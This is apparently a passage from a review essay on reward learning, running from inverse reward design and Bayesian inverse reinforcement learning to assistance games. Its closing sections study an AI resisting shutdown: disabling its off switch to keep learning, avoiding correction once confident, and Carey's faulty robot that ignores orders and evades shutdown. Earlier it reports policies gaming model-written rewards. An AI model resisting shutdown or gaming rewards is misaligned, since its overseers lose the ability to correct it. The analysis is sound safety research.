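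He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to move into the left lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from the target lane. The robot could propose situations from a set of about 274,000, which differed in the starting positions of the cars and cones. They compared its proposals with random situations and with the most crowded situations.

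With simulated designers, the method led to significantly lower regret than either alternative. It also tended to find situations where the current reward worked badly, although it did not search for failures directly. In one, the car crashed on an almost empty road, a case that a test engineer looking for crowded roads would probably have missed. The simulated designers were at least ten times noisier, in terms of β, than the inference assumed, so the test was less favourable to the method than one with a perfectly matched model.

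He and Dragan then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote rewards for the driving style they preferred instead of copying a path. There were four rounds of design for each way of choosing environments. With no true reward to compare against, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, including those against collisions, speeding and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the robot's proposals produced the fewest violations on average.

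Counting violations is an imperfect substitute for regret, because a car that follows another too closely breaks none of the seven rules. Some of the situations that the experts rated as the clearest failures involved no violation, including several in which the car narrowly missed another. This supports He and Dragan's argument that a robot should not look only for violations of rules already written down. However, this was a small study of experts from one institution, on one driving task.

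The method can propose only situations that someone has included in the set. In the driving tests, the new situations contained the same kinds of objects as the development set, with the other cars starting closer on average. A set of gardens without lava would never lead the robot to ask about lava. Someone has to notice the omission and add a lava feature. If Alice does, the robot can use all her earlier rewards to recompute the posterior with the extra weight.

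The amount of planning required is another obstacle. For each proposal, the robot considered 500 possible rewards in 64 candidate situations, so it had to solve 32,000 planning problems. This took four minutes because the simulated car was simple enough for the computer to plan 500 paths at once. At the speed He and Dragan report for planning one path at a time, it would have taken about three and a half hours. They note that using the method efficiently remains an open problem when each reward requires training an agent by trial and error.

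### Asking about environments met in use

Liampas proposed that a robot already in use save the environments it encounters until it has a batch, then choose one query for the whole batch. The person answers the query separately for each environment, and the posterior carries over to the next batch. Because the robot has to act before it gets these answers, Liampas combined the queries with the cautious planners described earlier.

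In simulation, active inverse reward design in one environment came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 queries, but never fully identified the reward. The new method identified it after 30 answers when it used batches of five environments and five queries per batch. With batches of ten, a single query was enough, because the simulated person answered it ten times. The comparison used a less computationally demanding way of choosing queries than the best one in the earlier work, so a stronger version of the single-environment method might narrow the gap.

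Answering ten times is a burden, so Liampas tried asking for one overall answer per batch instead. The posterior then did not converge on any reward. A reward that works best in one environment may be the worst in another, so there was often no clear overall answer. Ratner and colleagues' participants had a similar difficulty when writing one reward for all environments.

Liampas also introduced new features in later batches. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach its best performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. However, the simulation had a place for each feature from the start and set its value to zero until the feature was introduced. This resembles a robot that has a working lava sensor but has not encountered lava yet. A robot whose sensors mistake lava for grass could not detect that there was anything new to ask about.

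### Comparing paths instead of rewards

Recent methods still mostly choose informative questions, but they ask people to compare paths. In *CRED* (2026), the robot selects both an environment and two paths through it, asks which path the person prefers, and updates its belief about the reward weights. The choice of environment matters because the same route may cross different terrain in different environments.

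Mindermann and colleagues gave two reasons for asking about rewards. There are usually far fewer sensible rewards than paths to search through, and every path Alice sees is the best one under some reward, so it should be easier to understand than a random path. They did not test either advantage with people. Comparing paths has its own advantage, since the person doesn't have to understand weights.

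But people comparing two paths still need to notice what matters about them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, aimed comparisons at the features that a person's earlier input had left unresolved, and explained to the person which features to look at. In simulation, aiming the questions improved on standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the aimed questions and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward, and they worked better together. This is evidence that the quality of an answer depends partly on how the question is put, which simulated designers can't show.

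Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, avoid probabilities and keep the whole region of weights that agrees with a person's answers so far. The program then constructs a pair of outcomes to compare, chosen so that either answer will cut the region roughly in half. The number of questions needed therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. However, the method treats every answer as certain. If Alice misreads one question, her true weights are permanently excluded, whereas a posterior would only make them less probable. Shi and Knox present the method and its theory but don't test it on people.

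### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write a reward function from a description of the task, which could replace much of the designer's work. One program prompts a model for several rewards, trains an agent on each, and has the model revise the best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six similar methods and finds that high scores do not guarantee the intended behaviour. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

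These methods search for the single best reward and keep no posterior over what the person wanted. A better search can then lead to worse results, because it finds rewards that score well on the benchmark by any means the benchmark allows.

A detailed description of the task doesn't ensure a good reward function either. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a language model a realistic description of what a reward for insulin dosing should achieve. The reward it wrote agreed only weakly with the true reward on how to rank simulated outcomes, scoring 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. They also had language models use the same description to propose a small set of features and compare imagined outcomes. A reward with weights fitted to these comparisons scored 0.85. With a more detailed description, based on the code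 of the true reward, the directly written reward scored 0.21 and the fitted one 0.84.

The advantage held in most of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests, though not in one of the traffic tasks. This suggests that judging between two outcomes may be easier than writing down exact trade-offs, for a model as for a person. But no people answered the comparisons, and the researchers leave open whether people could make sense of imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible. Their method uses uncertainty to choose the next question, then outputs a single fitted reward.

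In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use wording closer to that of inverse reward design, calling model-written rewards "hypotheses". Their program copies a partly trained agent, trains each copy briefly under a different reward and compares how well the copies do the task. Its rankings of the rewards were unreliable early in training, because a weak agent had not yet reached the situations where the rewards differed. The hypotheses are about which reward is most useful for training. The program already has a measure of task success, so it doesn't need to infer what the person wants.

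To use a model-written reward as evidence in inverse reward design, we would need an observation model that describes how likely the language model is to write a given reward if the user wants something else. None of these three works provides one. Asking the same model for ten rewards would not solve this, because all ten would probably share the model's biases. Multiplying their likelihoods would repeat the mistake of counting Alice's dislike of grass five times.

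## Do uncertain rewards generalize better than fitted ones?

A program can use evidence from people to fit a single reward or to keep a posterior over rewards. Which works better in a new situation depends on what is new about it. If Alice's robot gets wheels that slip on turns, it faces new dynamics, because the same actions now lead to different places. If it starts behind the shed, where Alice never drove it, it faces new states made of familiar terrain. If it encounters lava, which none of the demonstrations involved, it faces a new feature. A method can handle one of these changes and fail at another, and most experiments test only one.

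### Fitting a reward that survives new dynamics

The strongest case for fitting is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to recover rewards that still work when the dynamics change. It trains a policy together with a second program, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert:

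D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)]

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), where f is a learned score for the step and π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s. The −log π(a|s) term is a bonus for randomness. Ideally, training ends with the policy matching the expert and D equal to one half everywhere, so f equals log π(a|s) for the expert's policy.

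That makes f a poor reward for a new environment if it can depend freely on the action, because it scores each action by how often the expert took it in the old one. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The reward g depends only on the current state, and h absorbs potential shaping, the ambiguity that made the kitchen-door reward fail in a second building. They proved that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the transition rule links the states closely enough. They also proved that only a state-based reward can lead to the right behaviour under every possible transition rule.

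"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports a test in which the walls of a maze were moved to block the route shown in the demonstrations. Only AIRL with a state-based reward reached the goal consistently. In another test, two front legs of a simulated four-legged robot called an ant were disabled and shrunk, and the ant was retrained on the reward learned from the healthy ant. It turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average. An ant trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy copied from the healthy ant by GAIL, an adversarial method that recovers no reward, scored −58.8.

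The state-based restriction lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On a simulated cheetah running task, AIRL scored 1,839.8 without the restriction and 891.9 with it. None of the methods in the transfer tests kept a posterior over rewards, so the results show that a single reward can transfer well, but not that it transfers better than a posterior would. Later variants described in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also learn a single reward, including one that handles noisy demonstrations better.

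Keeping many rewards doesn't by itself solve the problem of new dynamics. Lazzati and Metelli derived the average of the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy expert, using their prior that treats all policies alike. If the expert visits every state, this average is log π(a|s) after rescaling, which is the reward Fu and colleagues were trying to avoid. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli made every action move the agent in the opposite direction, then planned with average rewards of this kind. The resulting policies still largely repeated the expert's actions.

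The assumption that rewards depend only on states is what helped AIRL, and a Bayesian method could make the same assumption. Another option is to collect demonstrations under several transition rules, as Villin and colleagues do. Part of their regret bound shrinks with more demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of training environments.

### BROIL and states without demonstrations

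BROIL, which balances a policy's expected score against its conditional value at risk, starts from a posterior. Brown and colleagues find the best policy with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. The main unknowns are visit counts. The count u(s, a) is the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's total reward is the sum of u(s, a) × R(s, a), so it is linear in these counts. The counts have to be consistent with how the robot moves:

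Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ over s′, a′ of P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

The left side counts visits to s. The right side adds the probability of starting in s to the discounted arrivals. Within these constraints, the program maximizes BROIL's mixed objective, which weights the expected score by λ and the tail by 1 − λ. It chooses the visit counts and σ, the edge of the tail, together. Dividing u(s, a) by the total count for s gives the probability of taking action a in s. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

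A policy can be scored by its total reward (the absolute objective) or by its total reward minus the demonstrator's (the baseline-regret objective). The two objectives can favor different policies even with the same posterior. Suppose a robot can cross one red and one white square or go around over four white squares, as the demonstrator did. One possible reward gives −1 for white and −10 for red, and the other gives −4 for white and −5 for red. The shortcut totals −11 under the first reward and −9 under the second, while the long way totals −4 and −16. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore takes the shortcut under the absolute objective. Under the baseline-regret objective, the shortcut scores −7 and +7 and the long way scores 0 under both rewards, so the robot takes the long way.

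Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid with red and white squares. The robot saw one demonstration, which reached the exit over white squares only, and also had to plan for a corner with no demonstrations. With full weight on the worst 5% of cases, the baseline-regret policy avoided red entirely, while the absolute policy took a shortcut through one red square. The two comparison methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and LPAL (an older worst-case method that tries to match the demonstrator's feature counts), produced very random policies. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes moved away from the exit, and the LPAL policy avoided red but often took a long time to finish.

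BROIL beat the baselines on both average and tail scores. But Brown and colleagues scored every policy under the same posterior that BROIL had optimized, without a true reward to check against, which gave BROIL an advantage. The baselines also weren't trying to maximize reward under that posterior, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from caution. The clearest evidence about caution is that changing λ alone changed the route.

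### Ranking Atari games

BROIL needs a posterior, and the standard way of computing one requires solving a planning problem for every reward it considers. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this by using rankings of demonstrations instead of the demonstrations' individual actions. Their method, Bayesian REX, gives the probability that a ranking puts game j above game i as

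exp(β w·Φⱼ) / [exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ)]

where Φᵢ and Φⱼ are the feature totals of the two games. A neural network first learns to describe each screen with 64 features, partly through tasks such as predicting what comes next. The network then stays fixed, and only the reward weights w vary. Checking a candidate reward takes a little arithmetic and no planning, so a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. With the standard method, a single sample took more than ten hours on a powerful graphics card.

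The method learned from 12 ranked demonstrations of mediocre play in each of five Atari games. Agents trained on the posterior's average reward beat the best demonstration in every game, and in three games they outscored T-REX, which fits one reward to the same rankings. The agents played the same games that the demonstrations showed, so the experiment tested imitation rather than transfer to a changed environment.

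The two methods also learned their features differently, which could explain some of the gap. The single most probable reward from the same posterior is a closer comparison. It did slightly better than the average reward in Beam Rider and Breakout but worse in the other three games, including Enduro, where it scored 135 against the average reward's 488. Averaging therefore protected against one bad fit but had no consistent advantage.

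The posterior was more useful for spotting bad policies. In Beam Rider, a policy that never acts survives until the program times out after about 100,000 steps. Its true score is zero, but its average predicted score was 102.5, above the 57.6 of a policy that played properly. A point estimate would not have revealed the problem, but the posterior's value at risk at the 5% level did, at −1,557 for the inactive policy compared with 31.5 for the one that played properly.

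In Breakout, the same check ranked a good policy below a useless one. An agent with a true score of 401 had a value at risk of −370, while a policy that never released the ball had a value at risk of 1. The agent's value was low because its play was unfamiliar. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the agent was reaching states that no demonstration had shown, such as those near the top layers of bricks. Adding one ranked example of each policy corrected the order, raising the agent's value at risk to 289 and lowering the other policy's to −13.5.

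### Caution about a new feature

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) extended BROIL to continuous movements and unknown dynamics in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward, and adjusts the policy to improve those scores. It gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy scores worst. At α = 0.9 and λ = 0.15, each of these is weighted at 8.65 times its probability (0.15 + 0.85/0.1), while the others are weighted at 0.15 times theirs.

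The experiment closest to Alice's lava problem used a simulated two-joint arm that had to reach a target on a surface with one region of unknown value. The training data were five comparisons between demonstrations, none of which entered the region. In the tests, the target moved around and the region sometimes lay in the way. The posterior showed that the target was good, but the region's weight ranged from −1 to +1. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent in each area.

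| Method | What it optimizes | Steps in unknown region | Steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Similarity to the better demonstrations | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Preference-based learning | Most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | Average reward of the posterior | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | Average and worst cases of the same posterior | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL used the same posterior, so the fall from 13.5 to 1.7 steps is good evidence that caution had an effect. The average reward gave the region a positive weight even though no demonstration supported one. GAIL also stayed out of the region, but it rarely completed the task.

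These averages come from only three training runs per method, and results vary widely between episodes. The measure is also valid only if the region is best avoided. In a related experiment without demonstrations, Javed and colleagues gave the same kind of region an 80% chance of a bonus, and the cautious method still avoided it.

Caution also helped in a test without any new feature. A robot had to collect trash inside a white area after learning from only three comparisons. The average reward gave about the same weight to being in the white area as to picking up trash, so a robot trained on it had little reason to do the task and collected 1.6 pieces per episode. Many of the sampled rewards penalized the white area, so a cautious robot could not rely on points for staying there. The robot trained with PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while no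 other method exceeded 1.7. But Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of λ on both tasks, and a user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ that way.

### Mud that nobody demonstrated

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) tested a new terrain in a more realistic simulation. A person drove a wheeled robot, almost entirely on asphalt, through a part of a village that had no mud. The robot then had to cross other parts that had mud. The baseline, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, left the weight on mud at its starting value of zero and gave grass a weight of −0.304, so the robot preferred mud to grass.

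The Bayesian method considered 64 rewards, one for each way of giving grass, mud and asphalt a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. Before the robot set off, the method reduced the posterior to one set of weights. It used the lowest possible weight for a terrain if the uncertainty about that terrain was above a threshold, and the average otherwise. With a nearly uniform prior, the robot spent 21%, 0% and 0% of its path in mud in the three tests, compared with 31%, 17% and 90% for the baseline robot. Avoiding mud made the path about 63% longer in the second test but slightly shorter in the third.

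Although the results look like a success for caution, the cautious rule never applied to mud, because the measured uncertainty was 0.981 and the threshold was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot therefore used the average weight, −0.687, instead of −2. That average was negative largely because the allowed weights, −2, −1, 0 and 1, have a mean of −0.5. If the baseline had started its mud weight at −0.5 instead of zero, the weight would have stayed there and the baseline would also have preferred grass to mud.

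This experiment is therefore mainly evidence for a pessimistic prior. Ellis and colleagues also considered a stricter threshold of 0.95, which would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, because the demonstrator had avoided grass and so left its weight almost as uncertain as mud's. The robot would then have had no reason to prefer grass to mud.

A second version used a prior that favored some terrains over others. It reduced time in mud to 6% in the first test and also avoided mud completely in the other two. Such a prior helps only if someone knows in advance which terrains are likely to be bad.

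### What newer Bayesian methods change

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed much of the computational obstacle that had limited the older methods. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a probability distribution over Q-values, the expected total rewards of acting optimally after each action. The rewards then follow in one step:

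R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

QVIRL infers rewards from Q-values, which avoids the planning needed to compute Q-values from a reward. It can learn from raw pixels and doesn't need rankings or a short list of candidate rewards.

On two Atari games, QVIRL did about as well as IQ-Learn, a leading method that keeps a point estimate, scoring 19.7 against 20.0 in Pong and 701 against 740 in Space Invaders. In simulated driving and lunar landing, QVIRL reached expert performance with fewer demonstrations, but the other methods caught up when they had more. These results suggest that a method can now keep a posterior without losing much performance, though the posterior gives no clear advantage when demonstrations are plentiful and the environment stays the same.

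Bajgar and colleagues also compared average and cautious planning on 100 random grids of 64 squares each. The demonstrations covered at most 25 squares per grid, so the robot often had to plan through squares that had not been demonstrated. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100, QVIRL scored 70.8 when it planned with the average reward and 66.9 when it planned for the worst 10% of cases. Caution made almost no difference for a much slower method that samples from the true posterior, which scored 75.4 with average planning and 75.8 with cautious planning.

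Caution mattered much more when the posterior was wrong. AVRIL, an older fast method, was overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. AVRIL scored −22.2 with average planning, worse than random behaviour, and 36.7 with cautious planning. Caution can evidently make up for some overconfidence, but QVIRL's better posterior helped far more.

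QVIRL replaces the older ways of computing a posterior, but its main experiments don't test transfer to new environments, because the policies act in the same environments that the demonstrations came from. The experiment with the two-jointed arm is still the most direct test of a new feature, because it compares average and cautious planning with the same posterior.

| Method | What it keeps | Kind of shift tested | Result | Main limit |
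|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | One state-based reward | New dynamics | Disabled ant scored 130.3, against −58.8 for a copied policy | No comparison with a posterior |
| Average of compatible rewards (Lazzati and Metelli) | One average reward | New dynamics | Largely replayed the expert's actions | Small grids without chance |
| BROIL | Posterior, with adjustable caution | New states | Better average and tail than both baselines | Scored under its own posterior |
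| Bayesian REX | Posterior over 64 feature weights | No change of environment | Beat a fitted reward in three of five games | Ranked a good policy below a useless one |
| PG-BROIL | Posterior, with adjustable caution | New feature | 1.7 steps in the unknown region, against 13.5 with average planning | Three runs, and avoidance assumed to be right |
| Risk-averse navigation | One set of weights drawn from a posterior | New feature | No mud in two of three tests | Gain came largely from the prior |
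| QVIRL | Posterior over Q-values and rewards | New states | 70.8 with average planning, 66.9 with cautious planning | Same environment in training and test |

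## What changes when the agent learns from a person as it works?

The robots in these experiments finished learning about the reward before they started the task. Alice could instead stay in the garden while the robot works, so that it can learn from what she does, ask when it is unsure and stop when she objects. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled this arrangement as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game.

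### Two players and one reward

An assistance game adds a second player to the Markov decision process. The person and the robot each choose actions, and the next state depends on both. The reward function has a parameter θ, which could be the weights on dirt, grass and lava. The person knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over it and sees what the person does. Both players receive the same reward, computed with the true θ, so the robot does well only if the person gets what she wants.

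In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, and watching her only improves its estimate of what that reward is. Taken literally, inverse reinforcement learning would have the robot adopt the reward it infers as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could then try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the person.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can choose its actions based on the current state and its posterior over θ, without remembering the whole history. They also showed that finding the best pair amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see part of the state, in this case θ.

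That problem is still hard because the calculation plans for both players at once and must choose, at each step, a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. With five actions and ten possible rewards, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. More recently, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly.

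### Why the person may teach

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator does the task as well as she can. If a robot will act on what it learns from watching her, she can often get a better result by choosing actions that teach it what she wants.

In an example from the 2016 paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot sees them and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be any number from 0 to 1.

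Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02 points. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1 point, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 points on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Two staples lead to 92 × (1 − θ) points in total, and one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert working alone would have a reason to do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

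Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then had to earn reward from a random starting point. Expert demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. In the paper's illustrated example, the teaching demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random rewards, teaching led to significantly lower regret than expert demonstrations did. But the simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot used, so the experiment measures how much a very good teacher could help and doesn't show that people teach this well.

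Teaching worked best when the robot assumed an intermediate value of the rationality parameter β. When β is near zero, the robot learns nothing from what it sees. When β is very high, it expects many different rewards to produce the same path, so the person cannot show which one she means.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which a person can't correct a robot that doesn't expect teaching. One block sits on top of another. The person adds a third block, then the robot adds a fourth. A wide design needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall design needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

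Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability for the wide design. A person who wants that design has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one and ignores the robot, she is equally likely to choose the side or the top. After seeing a block at the side, the robot's probability for the wide design is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall design. If she places her block on top instead, the robot is sure that she wants the tall design and completes that. She can't get the wide design whatever she does. A higher β wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

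A robot that expects to be taught assumes that the person considers how it will react. Someone who wanted the tall design could have made that clear by placing her block on top, without giving anything up, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means she wants the wide design. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies when every goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling.

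The gain from expecting teaching depends on whether people teach. If they want the wide design 20% of the time, the robot that doesn't expect teaching completes the right design 80% of the time, whether or not people teach. The robot that expects it is right every time if people teach, but only 60% of the time if they don't, because half of those who want the tall design put their block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have worried about this sensitivity, but reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. That is true of the block example, but people can use this control only if they know how the robot will interpret them. The paper's tests were calculations, with no human participants.

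### Learning before the task or during it

The usual alternative is to learn a reward first and optimize it afterwards. In an assistance game, this means the person is present for a learning phase and then leaves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot's best policy after she leaves is to plan with the average reward under its posterior, because it can learn nothing more about what she wants.

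Suppose the robot has two hours in the garden and two jobs to do. Raking the leaves is worth 3 points. Digging up the flower bed is worth 10 if Alice wants vegetables there, which has probability 0.6, and −10 if she wants to keep the flowers. Alice is out for the first hour.

A robot that settled on its reward beforehand values the digging at 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. It does both jobs, in either order, for an expected total of 5. A robot that can still learn will rake first, ask Alice when she comes home, and dig only if she says yes. Its expected total is 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 points. It waits and asks because her answer could change what it should do next, so nobody had to program it to do either.

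If Alice had answered the question before she went out, the first robot would have expected 9 points too. But it is hard to know in advance what to ask. If the garden has 30 flower beds and the robot will reach only three this week, asking about all of them wastes 27 answers. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with observing that an assistant that learns as it acts can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

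Learning first does let people inspect the finished reward before anything acts on it. A robot that learns as it works may dig up the wrong garden bed before anyone has checked what it learned.

### The off-switch game

The flower bed example also explains why a robot might let Alice switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait, so the person can allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

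With the same numbers, acting at once is worth 2. If Alice never makes a mistake, she allows the digging when it is worth +10 and prevents it when it is worth −10, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring to her is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

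This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 − 10e | 0.2 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 0.05 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10e | 0.001 |

In each row, the robot does better by deferring if Alice is less likely to be wrong than it is. This rule holds only because the possible gain and loss are equal. If a bad action lost 100 points instead of 10, a robot that was 95% confident would defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time.

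Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to an error-free person is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The proof requires the person's decision to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning had a 50% chance of hitting the switch instead, waiting would be worth only 1, while acting would be worth 2.

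People are more likely to notice a big mistake than a small one, so the paper also considers a person who allows an action worth U points with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). At β = 0.1, she misjudges a 10-point action 27% of the time, and at β = 0.3 about 4.7% of the time. A robot with 95% confidence would override the first person and just barely defer to the second. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

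incentive to defer = σ² × (average slope of approval) − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope is how much the chance of approval rises for each extra point the action is worth. The incentive therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the action's value.

Deferring isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. In their calculations, giving a robot more uncertainty than its evidence justified made it defer more readily but also made it less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

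### When the agent has little left to learn

The best-known objection to this approach starts from the last row of the table. A robot that keeps learning will eventually be so confident that almost nobody is reliable enough to correct it. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this problem can begin much earlier, because the robot can foresee that it will learn more.

Suppose Alice errs one time in ten, so deferring is worth 5 when the robot is 60% confident. If the robot could disable its switch, watch her until it knew for certain what she wanted, and only then decide about the flower bed, that would be worth 6 in expectation. So it would disable the switch while still very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation of their game, in which the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information.

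Arbital develops the objection with an AI system that considers three rewards equally likely to be right. The system starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and learns that the first reward is wrong. If no single plan does well under both remaining rewards, shutting down can look better to the system than a compromise, since the programmers will then pursue the right reward. But the system would expect to do even better by avoiding shutdown, studying the programmers to learn which reward is right, and pursuing that reward itself.

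This is harmless in the flower-bed version, where the robot ends up doing exactly what Alice wants. But a robot could also learn the wrong thing and no longer accept correction. Astral Codex Ten published an exchange about this risk in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), between Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

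Russell replied that a robot could become certain of a terrible reward only if its prior had ruled out the better ones. A robot with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and continue to observe. He added that the same caution applies to observing, so a robot that might be blocking a train track while it watches should let people decide whether it stays there. If the robot's final reward were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

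Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to settle on a reward far from human values. Even a system with a perfect rule would not accept correction, though it would never need any.

Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of what people want and nobody could correct it. Russell's 99.9% doesn't answer this question, because it measures the error by how much people lose in the end. As the lava example showed, a reward can be almost right on average and still cause large regret. The case for uncertainty is stronger for systems that still have a lot to learn and can't easily avoid supervision while they learn.

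### An error the robot cannot doubt

A programming mistake can also make a robot refuse correction from the start, as in a game from Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). A safe action is worth 1 point and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the robot what to do.

In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot computes 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. In half of these cases the true value is −50. The robot is uncertain about θ, but neither value of θ gives −50 in its formula. These cases contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average score. The other 95% of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

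An off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't help, because a faulty robot expects to gain by continuing. Carey compares this robot with one whose program forces it to obey a shutdown order. With the second robot, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A correct robot scores 1 point and a faulty one is switched off and scores zero, so the average is 0.9.

The forced shutdown works only if the robot can't avoid the place where the person can give the order, because the faulty robot will avoid it if it can. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even a correct robot switch itself off. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour slightly lowers its reward, but fails if the detour raises its reward even slightly.

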